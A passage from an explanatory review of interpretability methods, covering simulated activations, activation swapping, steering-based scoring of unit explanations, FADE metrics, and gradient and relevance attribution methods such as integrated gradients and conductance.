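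They then replaced the part of the transcoder that computes the latents' activations with a language model, Llama 3 8B. For each latent, Llama read the explanation and the preceding text and rated how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. The transcoder's own vectors still determined what each latent added to the residual stream, so the explanations were needed only to predict the activations, as in ablation scoring.

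Llama's ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalization, which replaces each rating with the real activation of the same rank. For example, if a latent is inactive on 99.9% of tokens, all but the top 0.1% of its ratings become zero. The correction keeps Llama's ordering of the tokens but makes the ratings nonzero about as often as the latent's real activations.

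To measure the damage, they compared the altered model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) with the losses of earlier versions of Pythia saved during training.

| Version of the layer | Loss comparable to Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of training |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated | 10–15% of training |
| MLP output set to zero | About the same as with simulated activations |
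| Simulated activations without quantile normalization | Hardly any training |

A simulator that ignored the explanations and predicted zero activation for every latent would have done only slightly worse than Llama did using them. Replacing only some of the latents didn't help much. When Paulo and Belrose chose the latents with the best detection scores, the loss was similar to that from zeroing the same share of the transcoder. When they chose latents at random, it was higher. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

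Part of the reason is that only 32 of the 32,768 latents are active on each token, so a simulator that correctly recognizes 99% of the silent latents still marks more than 300 of them as active. Paulo and Belrose found that the simulator recognized only about 80%, which implies more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Since the transcoder keeps only the 32 highest activations, the false alarms displace latents that should be there. Quantile normalization removed many false alarms, but it also silenced latents that should have been active.

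The explanations may be only partly responsible for the poor result. Llama 3 8B is a fairly small model, and a stronger simulator might have made better use of the same explanations. The correction was also imprecise because it relied on only 10,000 ratings per latent. When Paulo and Belrose matched the ratings to the real activations on the test texts, the altered model did better than the one with the layer zeroed. They expect that 100,000 ratings per latent would give a similar improvement without using the test data, but the 10,000 already required 327 million predictions.

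Even so, the experiment exposes errors that are hard to see one unit at a time. Single-unit ablation scoring keeps every other unit's real activation, so a false alarm disturbs an otherwise normal model. When a simulator supplies the activations for the whole layer, the errors of thousands of explanations combine. An explanation can tell a reader roughly what a latent responds to and still be far too imprecise for simulated activations to replace the real ones.

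### Swapping activations between inputs

In what they call the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues test the stronger claim that a neuron is a causal mediator of the concept in its explanation. They need a task whose answer depends on the concept, such as "The year after Y is", where the answer is Y + 1. The model must already perform the task perfectly, so that a wrong answer after the swap can't be due to a lack of ability. As in the earlier example, they record the neuron's activation, z, on a source input s (the prompt with 2000) and insert it at the chosen token while the model processes a base input b (the prompt with 2023). The explanation passes if, for every pair of inputs,

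τ(M with a ← z, on b) = τ(M on s)

Here M is the model, a is the neuron's activation, and τ picks out the behaviour the task measures. In words, the model should answer the base question as if it had received the source question. If it answers 2001, the swap succeeded. If it still answers 2024, the neuron evidently didn't carry the year in a way that affected the answer. An answer such as 2011 also counts as a failure, even though the swap changed the output.

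Requiring an explanation to pass on every pair is very strict, so Huang and colleagues report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of pairs on which the swap produces the expected answer. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces this measure to research on causal abstraction, which relates detailed causal models to simpler ones.

Huang and colleagues also expected a concept such as "number" to be spread over many neurons, so they swapped the activations of whole groups at once. They chose six concepts that together account for about 27% of the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, and wrote two tasks for each. The table gives one task per concept.

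| Concept | Share of explanations | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
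| Plural inflection | 0.1% | We saw the trees, which | were |

For each task, they filled the prompt with at least 30 different words or phrases and formed 256 random pairs from the results. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations at the tokens that name the concept, such as "Canada". In later layers, they swapped them at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has usually moved the relevant information there.

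Huang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which neurons to swap. The first ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. The second chose neurons at random. The third, the token-activation correlation baseline, ranked them by how consistently they fired on the concept's tokens and not on the other tokens in the test prompts. For each ranking, the researchers swapped the top K percent of neurons, with K from 1 to 100, and called the resulting accuracy IIA@K.

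### What the swaps showed

The token-activation baseline did far better than the other two methods on every task. Using the GPT-4 explanations to decide which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, except for numbers, where it worked better than random choice but still much worse than the baseline.

Swapping all the neurons in a layer changed the answers as expected, especially in the first layer, so the neurons as a whole carried the information. In that layer, the top 20% of neurons in the token-activation ranking accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still more than a thousand of the 6,400 neurons in each layer of GPT-2 XL. In the middle and later layers, Huang and colleagues had to swap neurons across several consecutive layers to see an effect. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. This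 doesn't prove that single neurons have no effect, since other neurons may carry the same information.

The token-activation baseline also relies on firing, so its success shows that firing can help locate neurons that affect the answer. The failure was in GPT-4's written account of the firing. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, which used activations on the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from other texts without knowing the tasks. Still, the comparison shows that the test prompts contained useful information about which neurons to swap, and that the explanations mostly missed it.

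The explanations are at a further disadvantage when a concept is rare. Only 0.3% of them concern time expressions, so even the top 1% of neurons would usually include many whose explanations are about something else. Including these neurons would make the GPT-4 ranking resemble a random one, however good the few relevant explanations were. This might help explain why numbers, the most common concept, were the exception. It explains the result for verbs less well, because 9% of explanations concern verbs and the GPT-4 ranking still did no better than random.

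### Whether a failed swap only means the wrong task

A neuron that fails the test on "The year after Y is" might still help the model use years in other tasks, such as working out someone's age or deciding when to close a bracket in a reference list. Huang and colleagues accept that neurons with the same vague explanation can do different jobs. For example, a first-layer neuron described as "numerical values" might detect a number, while a middle-layer neuron with the same description might help compare two numbers. This is partly why they wrote two tasks per concept.

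In reply to the objection, they argue that even one task on which the swap succeeds would be strong evidence for an explanation. A failure is weaker evidence against it, because the swap might succeed on another task, but each further failure should lower confidence that the explanation accounts for any of the model's behaviour.

This is a reasonable way to weigh the evidence, but two tasks are few for a concept as broad as verbs or locations. A failure also counts for less if the neuron was unlikely to matter for that task even if its explanation was right. This is hard to judge from an explanation such as "years", which doesn't specify what the model uses the year for. The results are therefore better evidence against using these explanations to choose neurons for editing than against the neurons affecting something related to the concept.

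Swapping activations can miss an effect even on a well-chosen task. Suppose a neuron has the same activation on every year and makes all four-digit numbers more likely. Swapping its activation between 2023 and 2000 changes nothing, so the neuron would fail the test even though it affects the prediction of years. To find that effect, a researcher has to set the neuron to a value it doesn't have on either prompt and see which tokens become more likely.

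## Testing effect claims by amplifying the unit and reading the output

To test an explanation by steering, researchers raise the unit's activation, generate text with the model, and check whether that text matches the explanation. The test resembles a common use of explanations, which is to find a unit that pushes the model's output in a desired direction.

The researcher still has to decide how hard to push the unit and how to judge whether the resulting text matches.

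### Intervention scoring

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for latents whose effects are easier to describe than their inputs. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B made the model output words associated with reputation. It fired in contexts where such words were likely to come next, but those contexts had no simple description. The latent's detection score was only 0.6. An explainer can describe such a latent's effect just by noticing which words become more common, whereas describing when it fires requires working out roughly what the model computed beforehand.

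The procedure starts with 40 passages on which the latent fires, spread evenly over five levels of activation. The researchers cut each passage off at the first token where the latent is active. They use ten of the resulting prompts for writing the explanation and the other 30 for scoring.

For each of its ten prompts, the explainer model, Llama 3.1 8B, gets a list of the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers steered the latent at the last token. It receives no activations. In one worked example given to the explainer, the prompt is "Given 4x is less than 10," the tokens with the largest increases are "4", "10", "40" and "2", and the explanation is "numbers".

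For scoring, the model being studied continues each of the 30 prompts twice, for at most eight tokens each time. In the second run, the researchers add a fixed amount to the latent's activation at the last token of the prompt and at every token after that. A scorer model then reads the passage, followed by a statement that it contains an amplified amount of something, and the researchers record the probability the scorer assigns to the explanation as the name of that something. The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained as an assistant, because Paulo and colleagues wanted well-calibrated probabilities.

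The intervention score is

S = E[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

Here z is the explanation, i is a steered passage, g is a normal passage from the same prompt, and p is the scorer's probability. E is the average over prompts and passages. In practice, each prompt has one passage of each kind. Suppose the scorer gives "numbers" a probability of 0.01 after the normal passage and 0.04 after the steered one. That prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.39. If steering doesn't change the explanation's probability, the prompt contributes zero. A very broad explanation such as "words" would also gain little, because it fits the normal passage just as well.

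A strong enough push can make any latent look easy to explain, for instance by making the model repeat one word forever. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at the same strength of intervention. They define strength by how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

σ = E[Σ P(t | x) log(P(t | x) / P′(t | x))]

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary, P is the model's normal probability for the token after prompt x, and P′ is its probability under steering. The divergence is zero if steering doesn't change these probabilities. If the model was equally likely to continue with "war" or "peace", and steering raises "war" to 90%, the divergence is about 0.51. For each latent, the researchers use binary search to find a steering amount that brings σ within about 10% of the target. A latent with a weak influence on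 the output is therefore steered by a larger amount than one with a strong influence.

The score has no fixed maximum, so it needs baselines. On layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, explanations of real latents scored higher than the same explanations shuffled among latents. They also scored higher than explanations written for the latents of an SAE with random weights, especially when the intervention was stronger. The random SAE's latents had uninterpretable effects even in late layers, so a strong intervention alone did not produce a high score. Real latents scored higher in later layers, probably because fewer layers stand between them and the output.

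Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between a latent's intervention score and its fuzzing score. Latents whose firing was hard to explain tended to have effects that were a little easier to explain. But the two scores rate different explanations of each latent, one written from activating examples and the other from the tokens that steering promotes. The correlation therefore compares how easy a latent's firing and its effect are to describe, and doesn't test whether a good explanation of the firing predicts the effect.

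### Writing a description from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two other ways to write an output-based description. The cheaper one to understand, VocabProj, needs no run of the model at all. It takes the vector v that the unit adds to the residual stream and computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream just before the unembedding matrix, W_U. Applying both to the unit's vector gives w, which has one score for every token in the vocabulary. The unit should promote the tokens with the highest scores and suppress those with the lowest. GPT-4o mini receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and describes what they have in common.

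VocabProj projects the unit's vector directly onto the vocabulary, so it misses any effect the unit has through later layers, which also read the residual stream. For example, an early unit could write a signal that means nothing when projected onto the vocabulary but causes a later neuron to promote "war".

The second method, TokenChange, includes such indirect effects because it runs the model. The researchers take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, record all the logits, and repeat the run with the unit held at a high value m. For each token t, they compute

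Δ(t) = mean[logit of t with the unit at m − normal logit of t]

where the mean covers all positions in all the passages. The explainer then gets the 20 tokens at each end of the list. In practice, TokenChange often produced descriptions similar to those from VocabProj.

Both methods take far less compute than collecting top-activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP units of Gemma-2 2B, VocabProj takes about 140 times less compute and TokenChange about 390 times less, even when that collection draws on only 25,000 short passages.

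A list of promoted tokens describes some units' functions poorly. In OpenAI's example, a unit fires on periods and adds one to a count of sentences. Raising its activation might affect where the model ends a paragraph, but nobody could infer counting from the tokens it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention units that track position as another case. The limitation applies less to formal roles that have tokens of their own, such as closing a bracket. It also affects writing explanations more than testing them by steering, because a judge who reads whole passages could in principle notice that the sentences have become shorter. That would be hard to notice in passages of a few words.

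### Picking the steered text out of three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether a description matches a unit's effect by asking a judge model to identify the texts written while that unit was steered. They steer the unit at four settings of its activation, two positive and two negative, chosen so that the KL divergence from the model's normal output is 0.25 or 0.5. At each setting, the model continues three open-ended beginnings, "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens, which gives a set of 12 texts. They make two more sets by steering two other units chosen at random. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets, then chooses which set came from the described unit. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

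One latent had the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". When its activation was raised, the model continued "I think" with a complaint about an epidemic of flies in restaurants. When it was lowered, the model wrote about films, job applications and software, with no obvious theme.

Stronger steering would make the theme more obvious, but it also degrades the text. At a divergence of 1, a latent related to buying made the model write "purchase" over and over. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test on 800 latents with divergences of 0.5 and 1 and got similar results, so they kept the milder settings.

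An input test accompanies this output test. Given the description, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. Each sentence is scored by the unit's highest activation on any token. The description passes if the average score is higher for the first five sentences than for the unrelated ones.

The output test doesn't show whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a concept. The judge has to find the set of texts where the described words or themes are most prominent, and each set mixes texts from raising and lowering the activation. The earlier neurons A and B have the same activations but push "war" in opposite directions. Raising A produces talk of war, and so does lowering B far enough. The description "war" could therefore pass for both neurons, and someone who wanted to stop the model from talking about war still wouldn't know which one to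 remove. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they did not separate promoting a concept from suppressing it.

The comparison with random units is also fairly easy. If the other two sets are about cooking and programming, a judge could match "politics" to a unit that promotes only the names of months in election reports. A set from a unit with a similar vector would be a harder test of whether the description is specific enough, just as related passages are a harder test for detection than random ones.

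### Results by method

The study covered 12,160 units in four models: SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B (4,160), Llama 3.1 8B (2,560) and GPT-2 small (2,880), and 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latents came from SAEs trained on the residual stream or on MLP layer outputs. For most units, the activation-based descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public explanations of units.

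On residual-stream latents of Gemma-2, the judge chose the right set for 49.2% of the activation-based descriptions, 54.9% of those from TokenChange and 56.5% of those from VocabProj (each ± about 2.2 points). Across the four main groups of units, the output-based methods did better than the activation-based descriptions on the output test but worse on the input test.

The raw percentages include lucky guesses. Suppose the judge recognizes the right set for a share k of the descriptions and guesses on the rest. The share it gets right is then

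s = k + (1 − k)/3

Solving for k gives about 24% for the activation-based descriptions and 35% for VocabProj. Under this simple model, output-based descriptions are considerably more informative about steering, but the judge can't use most of them either.

Scores for other groups of latents are less favourable to the output-based methods. Each cell in the table gives the percentage that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test.

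| Description based on | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP latents | GPT-2 small, residual latents | GPT-2 small, MLP latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.4, 49.6 | 44.4, 44.1 | 39.7, 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2, 48.2 | 23.7, 42.8 | 6.3, 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4, 53.1 | 25.4, 43.4 | 6.1, 36.5 |
| All three, raw data pooled | 62.7, 51.6 | 60.4, 47.2 | 50.2, 37.1 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 39.1, 55.5 | 42.4, 46.9 | 24.4, 37.2 |

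VocabProj did slightly worse than top-activating examples on the output test in two of the three groups, although the differences are within the margins of error. For MLP latents in GPT-2 small, no method did much better than guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP units are harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually. VocabProj also did worse in early layers than in late ones, as one would expect if it misses computation in the layers between the unit and the output.

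Giving the explainer the top-activating examples together with both token lists helped more consistently. In these three groups, the resulting descriptions had pass rates on the input test 6 to 16 points higher than descriptions based on the examples alone. Information about what a latent promotes evidently helps a language model infer what makes it fire.

Joining the finished descriptions usually worked better on the output test than pooling the raw data, perhaps because a judge can match short descriptions more easily. If so, the score depends partly on how an explanation is worded, and a difference of a few points between methods may be unrelated to how accurately they describe the unit.

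Input scores for neurons and SAE latents are hard to compare because a description is more likely to pass by chance on a neuron. On the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, activation-based descriptions passed 85.6% of the time, TokenChange 74% and VocabProj 71.2%. But a neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so even an irrelevant description should pass about half the time. An SAE latent can stay at zero on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure. The 71.2% for neurons is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the 20.2% for Llama's MLP latents.

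### How noisy the judge is

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, so they test many units. They also compared the judge with three graduate students who did the same matching task for 100 latents. The judge did better than the students and passed a statistical test of whether it can stand in for human annotators. In a separate study, six students rated descriptions of 100 latents directly. They preferred activation-based descriptions for explaining when a latent fires, VocabProj descriptions for explaining its effect, and pooled descriptions for both. VocabProj's advantage was smaller than in the automated test.

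This makes the averages reasonably trustworthy, but verdicts on individual units much less so. Under the guessing model above, about 38% of the VocabProj descriptions that passed on Gemma-2's residual latents passed by luck, as did about 52% of the activation-based descriptions that passed. Someone choosing a latent to steer with would need to repeat the test with new random sets before relying on a pass.

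Descriptions that pass by luck also affect the earlier comparison of 100 latents, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these two tests to decide which descriptions to include. In one of the pairs with no clear relation, one description of the latent is "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events" and the other is concepts of self-reflection and purpose. The latent may respond to one thing and promote another, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

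The pairs that made sense together are better evidence that a latent's input-based and output-based descriptions can differ. One latent fired on references to political events and milestones, and its output-based description concerned days, weeks and months. Such a latent might prepare the model to give a date when it reads about an election. In another pair, the output-based description was the more general one, covering birdwatching and ornithology as a whole.

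### Waking latents that seemed dead

Some SAE latents, called dead latents, never fire on the text that researchers use to find top-activating examples. They make up up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma-2 SAEs. Researchers can't describe these latents from their activations, but the latents still have vectors, so VocabProj and TokenChange can describe what they would do if they fired.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead latents and tried to find inputs that would activate them. For each latent, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the output-based descriptions, and the researchers built another 1,450 short sequences from the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses. 62% of the residual-stream latents (491) and 9.1% of the MLP latents (85) activated on at least one of these inputs.

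VocabProj described one of the revived latents, in layer 23, as related to gaming, players and game mechanics. The latent fired on a phrase about player agency and branching narratives. Steering it made the model continue "The explanation is simple:" with a sentence about a game update. The input and output both concern games, and the latent looks like an ordinary one that the original text sample happened to miss.

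Most of the revivals are less convincing than this. In 73% of them, a successful input was just the marker that opens every text followed by a single token, an input that hardly occurs in normal use. Only 12% of the revived latents fired on any of Gemini's sentences. Each latent also had 1,600 chances to fire, so some might have fired even if the tokens had been chosen at random. The experiment shows that "dead" often means only that a latent didn't fire on a particular sample of text. It is weaker evidence that the output-based descriptions were right about what activates these latents.

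### Separating four ways an explanation can fail

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines a steering test with three tests of firing. It gives each unit four separate scores, so a researcher can see how an explanation is wrong.

**Clarity** measures whether someone could use the explanation to activate the unit. A language model writes texts that express the described concept, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts. The score is

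G = |2q − 1|

where q is the share of all pairs (one written text and one random text) in which the written text has the higher activation. If q is 0.9, the clarity is 0.8. If the unit can't tell the two kinds of text apart, q is about 0.5 and the clarity is about zero. Taking the absolute value gives credit to a neuron that encodes a concept by a low activation.

**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts only. The researchers sample texts from the highest activations and from lower levels, and a language model rates whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. They drop the partial cases and calculate G for the rest.

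**Purity** uses these ratings to measure whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average precision,

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁)pⱼ

where rⱼ and pⱼ are the recall and precision obtained by treating every activation above the jth threshold as a detection of the concept. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 texts express the concept, and 10 unrelated texts have even higher activations than those, while the other 980 have lower ones. Responsiveness is 0.98, because the concept texts still beat nearly all the others. Purity is only 0.33, because the unit's strongest activations are all on something else.

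**Faithfulness** is the steering test. The model continues random natural texts while the researchers change the unit's activation by several different factors, and a language model rates how often the concept appears. The score is

F = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

Here R lists the share of continuations that express the concept at each factor, and R₀ is the share when the unit is set to zero. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit at zero and in 20% at the best factor, the faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18. It reaches 1 if, at some factor, every continuation expresses the concept.

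Because the formula takes the largest share over several factors, random variation will push the score slightly above zero even for a unit with no effect. The score also records only increases. Puri and colleagues point out that it is badly suited to inhibitory neurons, which make a concept less likely. Most concepts are already rare in random continuations, so such a neuron has little to remove. The factors for neurons include negative ones, so reversing the neuron's activation may make the concept appear, but the score would not show that the neuron normally suppresses it.

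Different combinations of scores indicate different problems. The first four rows of the table are based on examples from Puri and colleagues, and the last two follow from the definitions.

| Scores | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The explanation is close but not specific enough | "Belt" for a unit that fires on "under someone's belt" |
| Low clarity and purity | The unit also reacts to many unrelated words | A unit that fires strongly on "each" but on much else too |
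| Low purity only | The unit has several meanings and the explanation covers the main one | A polysemantic neuron |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The explanation is too broad | "Animals" for a unit that fires only on pets |
| Low faithfulness only | The explanation is right about firing, but steering doesn't produce the concept | "Competitive business text" for a unit that promotes "war" |
| High faithfulness, the others low | The explanation names the effect and misses the trigger | "War" for the same unit |

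Low faithfulness is the hardest pattern to interpret because the unit may promote something other than what it responds to, it may have almost no effect, or the amplification factors may have been too small.

Puri and colleagues applied the tests to random samples of 1,000 units, with each sample taken from one layer of a model. They compared four sources of explanations for SAE latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. One source, TF-IDF, picks out words that are unusually frequent in a latent's activating texts. Another, the unembedding method, uses the tokens that the latent's vector promotes. A third, their own pipeline, uses top-activating examples and an improved prompt.

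| Source | Faithfulness | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Their own pipeline | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| TF-IDF | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The unembedding method had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, which matches the main pattern Gur-Arieh and colleagues found with a different test. The size of its lead in faithfulness is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same study, the explanations from Neuronpedia and from the improved pipeline both have a faithfulness of 0.17, so a change in the run or the settings can apparently shift this score by 0.04, half the gap between the methods here.

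MLP neurons had much lower faithfulness than latents, at about 0.01 in layer 20. This comparison is probably biased against the neurons. For a latent, the researchers scaled the highest activation they had seen on natural text, but for a neuron they multiplied its current activation. Many neurons may therefore have been increased only slightly, because multiplying a number close to zero leaves it close to zero.

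For the latents, the improved pipeline raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 but didn't change faithfulness. Adding 20 worked examples to the explainer's prompt also raised clarity, from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Showing the explainer 50 activating texts instead of 5 made no difference to faithfulness either. Explanations by Llama 3.2 1B, a very weak explainer, scored only 0.10 on faithfulness, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for larger models. A competent description of what makes a latent fire therefore seems to carry some information about its effect, but describing the firing more carefully didn't add more.

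## The view that units should be explained by their contribution

Steering shows what a unit does at an activation the researcher has chosen. To find out why a model answered "Austin" to a particular question, a researcher needs to know how much each unit affected the answer at its actual activation. This is the unit's contribution, which attribution methods estimate from gradients.

Gradient-based methods are appealing partly because the simplest one, activation times gradient, leaves every activation in the model unchanged. It also takes little compute. Ablating every neuron of GPT-2 XL one at a time would take 307,200 runs of the model for each text. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients, gives the gradient of one output with respect to all of those neurons.

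### From gradients to contributions

Suppose an output y depends on a unit's activation a, with everything else fixed. Zero ablation lowers the output by y(a) − y(0). A researcher who knows only the gradient at a, written y′(a), can follow the tangent line back to zero:

y(0) ≈ y(a) − a·y′(a)

Rearranging gives

y(a) − y(0) ≈ a·y′(a)

The right-hand side is the activation times the gradient, so this simplest attribution is a first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation. The estimate is exact when y is linear, as in the earlier three-input example.

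Activation times gradient can be a poor estimate of the effect of ablation when y is curved. If y = a² and a = 3, ablation lowers the output from 9 to 0. The gradient is 2a, or 6, so the estimate is 18, twice the real effect. It is too high because the curve is steeper at 3 than anywhere between 0 and 3.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, use the average slope along the way. Starting from a baseline activation a′, the attribution is

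IG = (a − a′) ∫₀¹ y′(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

With a baseline of zero, the average slope of a² between 0 and 3 is 3, so the attribution is 3 × 3 = 9, the same as ablation. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a few points. Ten equally spaced points ending at 3 give 9.9, and a single point gives 18 again.

When only one unit varies, integrated gradients give the same result as ablation but take more computation. The method becomes useful when the path changes many variables together. Suppose y is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1, so ablation assigns no effect to either. On a straight path from zero, the two activations raise the output together until each reaches 0.5, so integrated gradients attribute 0.5 to each unit. The attributions add up to the output's total change from the baseline,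 a property called completeness.

Completeness is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue for their method. Others are that a variable with no influence on the output should get zero, and that two networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from baseline to input, could satisfy a short list of these axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, found that the proof doesn't carry over to neural networks. It relied on a theorem about sharing costs, in which extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output can fall as an input rises.

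Lundstrom and colleagues show that routes that double back on themselves also satisfy the axioms, although the theorem excludes them. They repair the theorem by adding an axiom that rules out negative attributions for functions that never decrease. Many routes still satisfy all the axioms, so the straight line is a sensible convention but not the only correct way to divide an output among units under those axioms.

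### Passing the attribution through a hidden unit

Researchers first used integrated gradients to attribute an output to the model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to units inside the network and called the result conductance:

Cond(a) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a)(∂a/∂xᵢ) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real image x. The term ∂a/∂xᵢ measures how much pixel i changes the unit's activation, and ∂y/∂a measures how much the activation changes the output. Their product is the part of the pixel's influence on the output that passes through the unit, and the sum adds this up over all pixels.

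Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan's own implementation was slow enough that they limited one analysis to 100 images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018), the sum over pixels turns out to be unnecessary. Since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which pixel i changes along the path, the chain rule gives

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂a/∂xᵢ) = da/dt

Conductance is therefore

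Cond(a) = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a)(da/dt) dt ≈ Σₖ (∂y/∂a)ₖ (aₖ − aₖ₋₁)

At each step along the path, the researcher multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation, then sums these products over all the steps. One backward pass per step computes the gradients for every unit. If y = a² and the activation goes from 0 to 3, the sum approaches 9 as the steps get smaller, however unevenly the activation rises.

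Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters. A filter, or channel, is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and compared the drop in the predicted class's score with the conductance. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient, so the test favours activation times gradient.

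They also removed the filters with the highest conductance, several together, until the model's answer changed. This took 3.7 filters on average, and only three images needed more than ten. In another test, they used each measure to pick a few filters and trained a small classifier on those filters alone. The table gives the accuracy for each measure, combined over four sets of five classes.

| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
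|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Activation times gradient | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Most of the improvement over activation came from including the gradient. Averaging the gradient along a path helped further, mainly when the classifier was limited to very few filters.

On a small classifier of handwritten digits, averaging the gradients made almost no difference. Shrikumar and colleagues set a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline values and checked how well the neurons' attributions predicted the change in output. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for their faster version of conductance and 255.3 for the plain gradient times the difference from baseline. They don't expect plain gradients to do as well in general, because plain gradients fail when an output has levelled off. DeepLIFT, an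 older method that also compares activations with a baseline but needs no integral, had an error of 145.7 and ran in 15 seconds instead of 564. However, DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

### Choosing examples by relevance

Choosing inputs by a unit's contribution can change how the unit is explained. An explainer usually works from the inputs on which a unit fires most. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) instead choose the inputs on which the unit contributes most to a prediction, a method they call relevance maximisation.

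They measure relevance by starting from the score of one class and dividing it backwards through the network, layer by layer. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, the share it passes back to neuron i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ)Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i added to j's input, and zⱼ is the total from all neurons. If j has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from the next layer. A neuron that fires strongly but feeds only inactive neurons gets no relevance.

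Achtibat and colleagues find examples for a channel by ranking the images in a dataset by the total or maximum relevance of the channel's neurons. The ranking depends on the class, so one channel can have different examples for different predictions.

They used the method on an image classifier that had labelled a picture as a safe. An attribution map showed that the model relied on a band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. They took the channels that contributed most in that region. The images that most activated these channels suggested that the channels detected white strokes. The images on which the channels were most relevant suggested that they specifically detected white strokes in written characters.

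One of the channels, 361, also supported correct predictions for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, because many training pictures of these objects carried similar watermarks. For pumas it helped the model recognize whiskers, and for spiderwebs the web itself. "White strokes" is a fair description of when the channel fires, but someone who read only that would have no reason to suspect that the model used watermarks to recognize household objects.

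Setting the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero changed the model's confidence, so those channels contributed to its answer. They weren't necessary for it, because the model still recognized the safe.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested their explanations on people recruited online, with 25 participants per method. Participants judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. Those who saw relevance-based examples together with maps for individual channels recognized the influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. The figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, the best of the four methods that show only one map per image. This supports explaining a prediction through its units, but it doesn't show that relevance is a better way to choose examples than activation, because no participant saw activation-based examples.

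Ranking by the highest relevance also leaves out the inputs on which a unit counts against a class. Explaining a unit that mainly suppresses "safe" would require examples from the bottom of the ranking.

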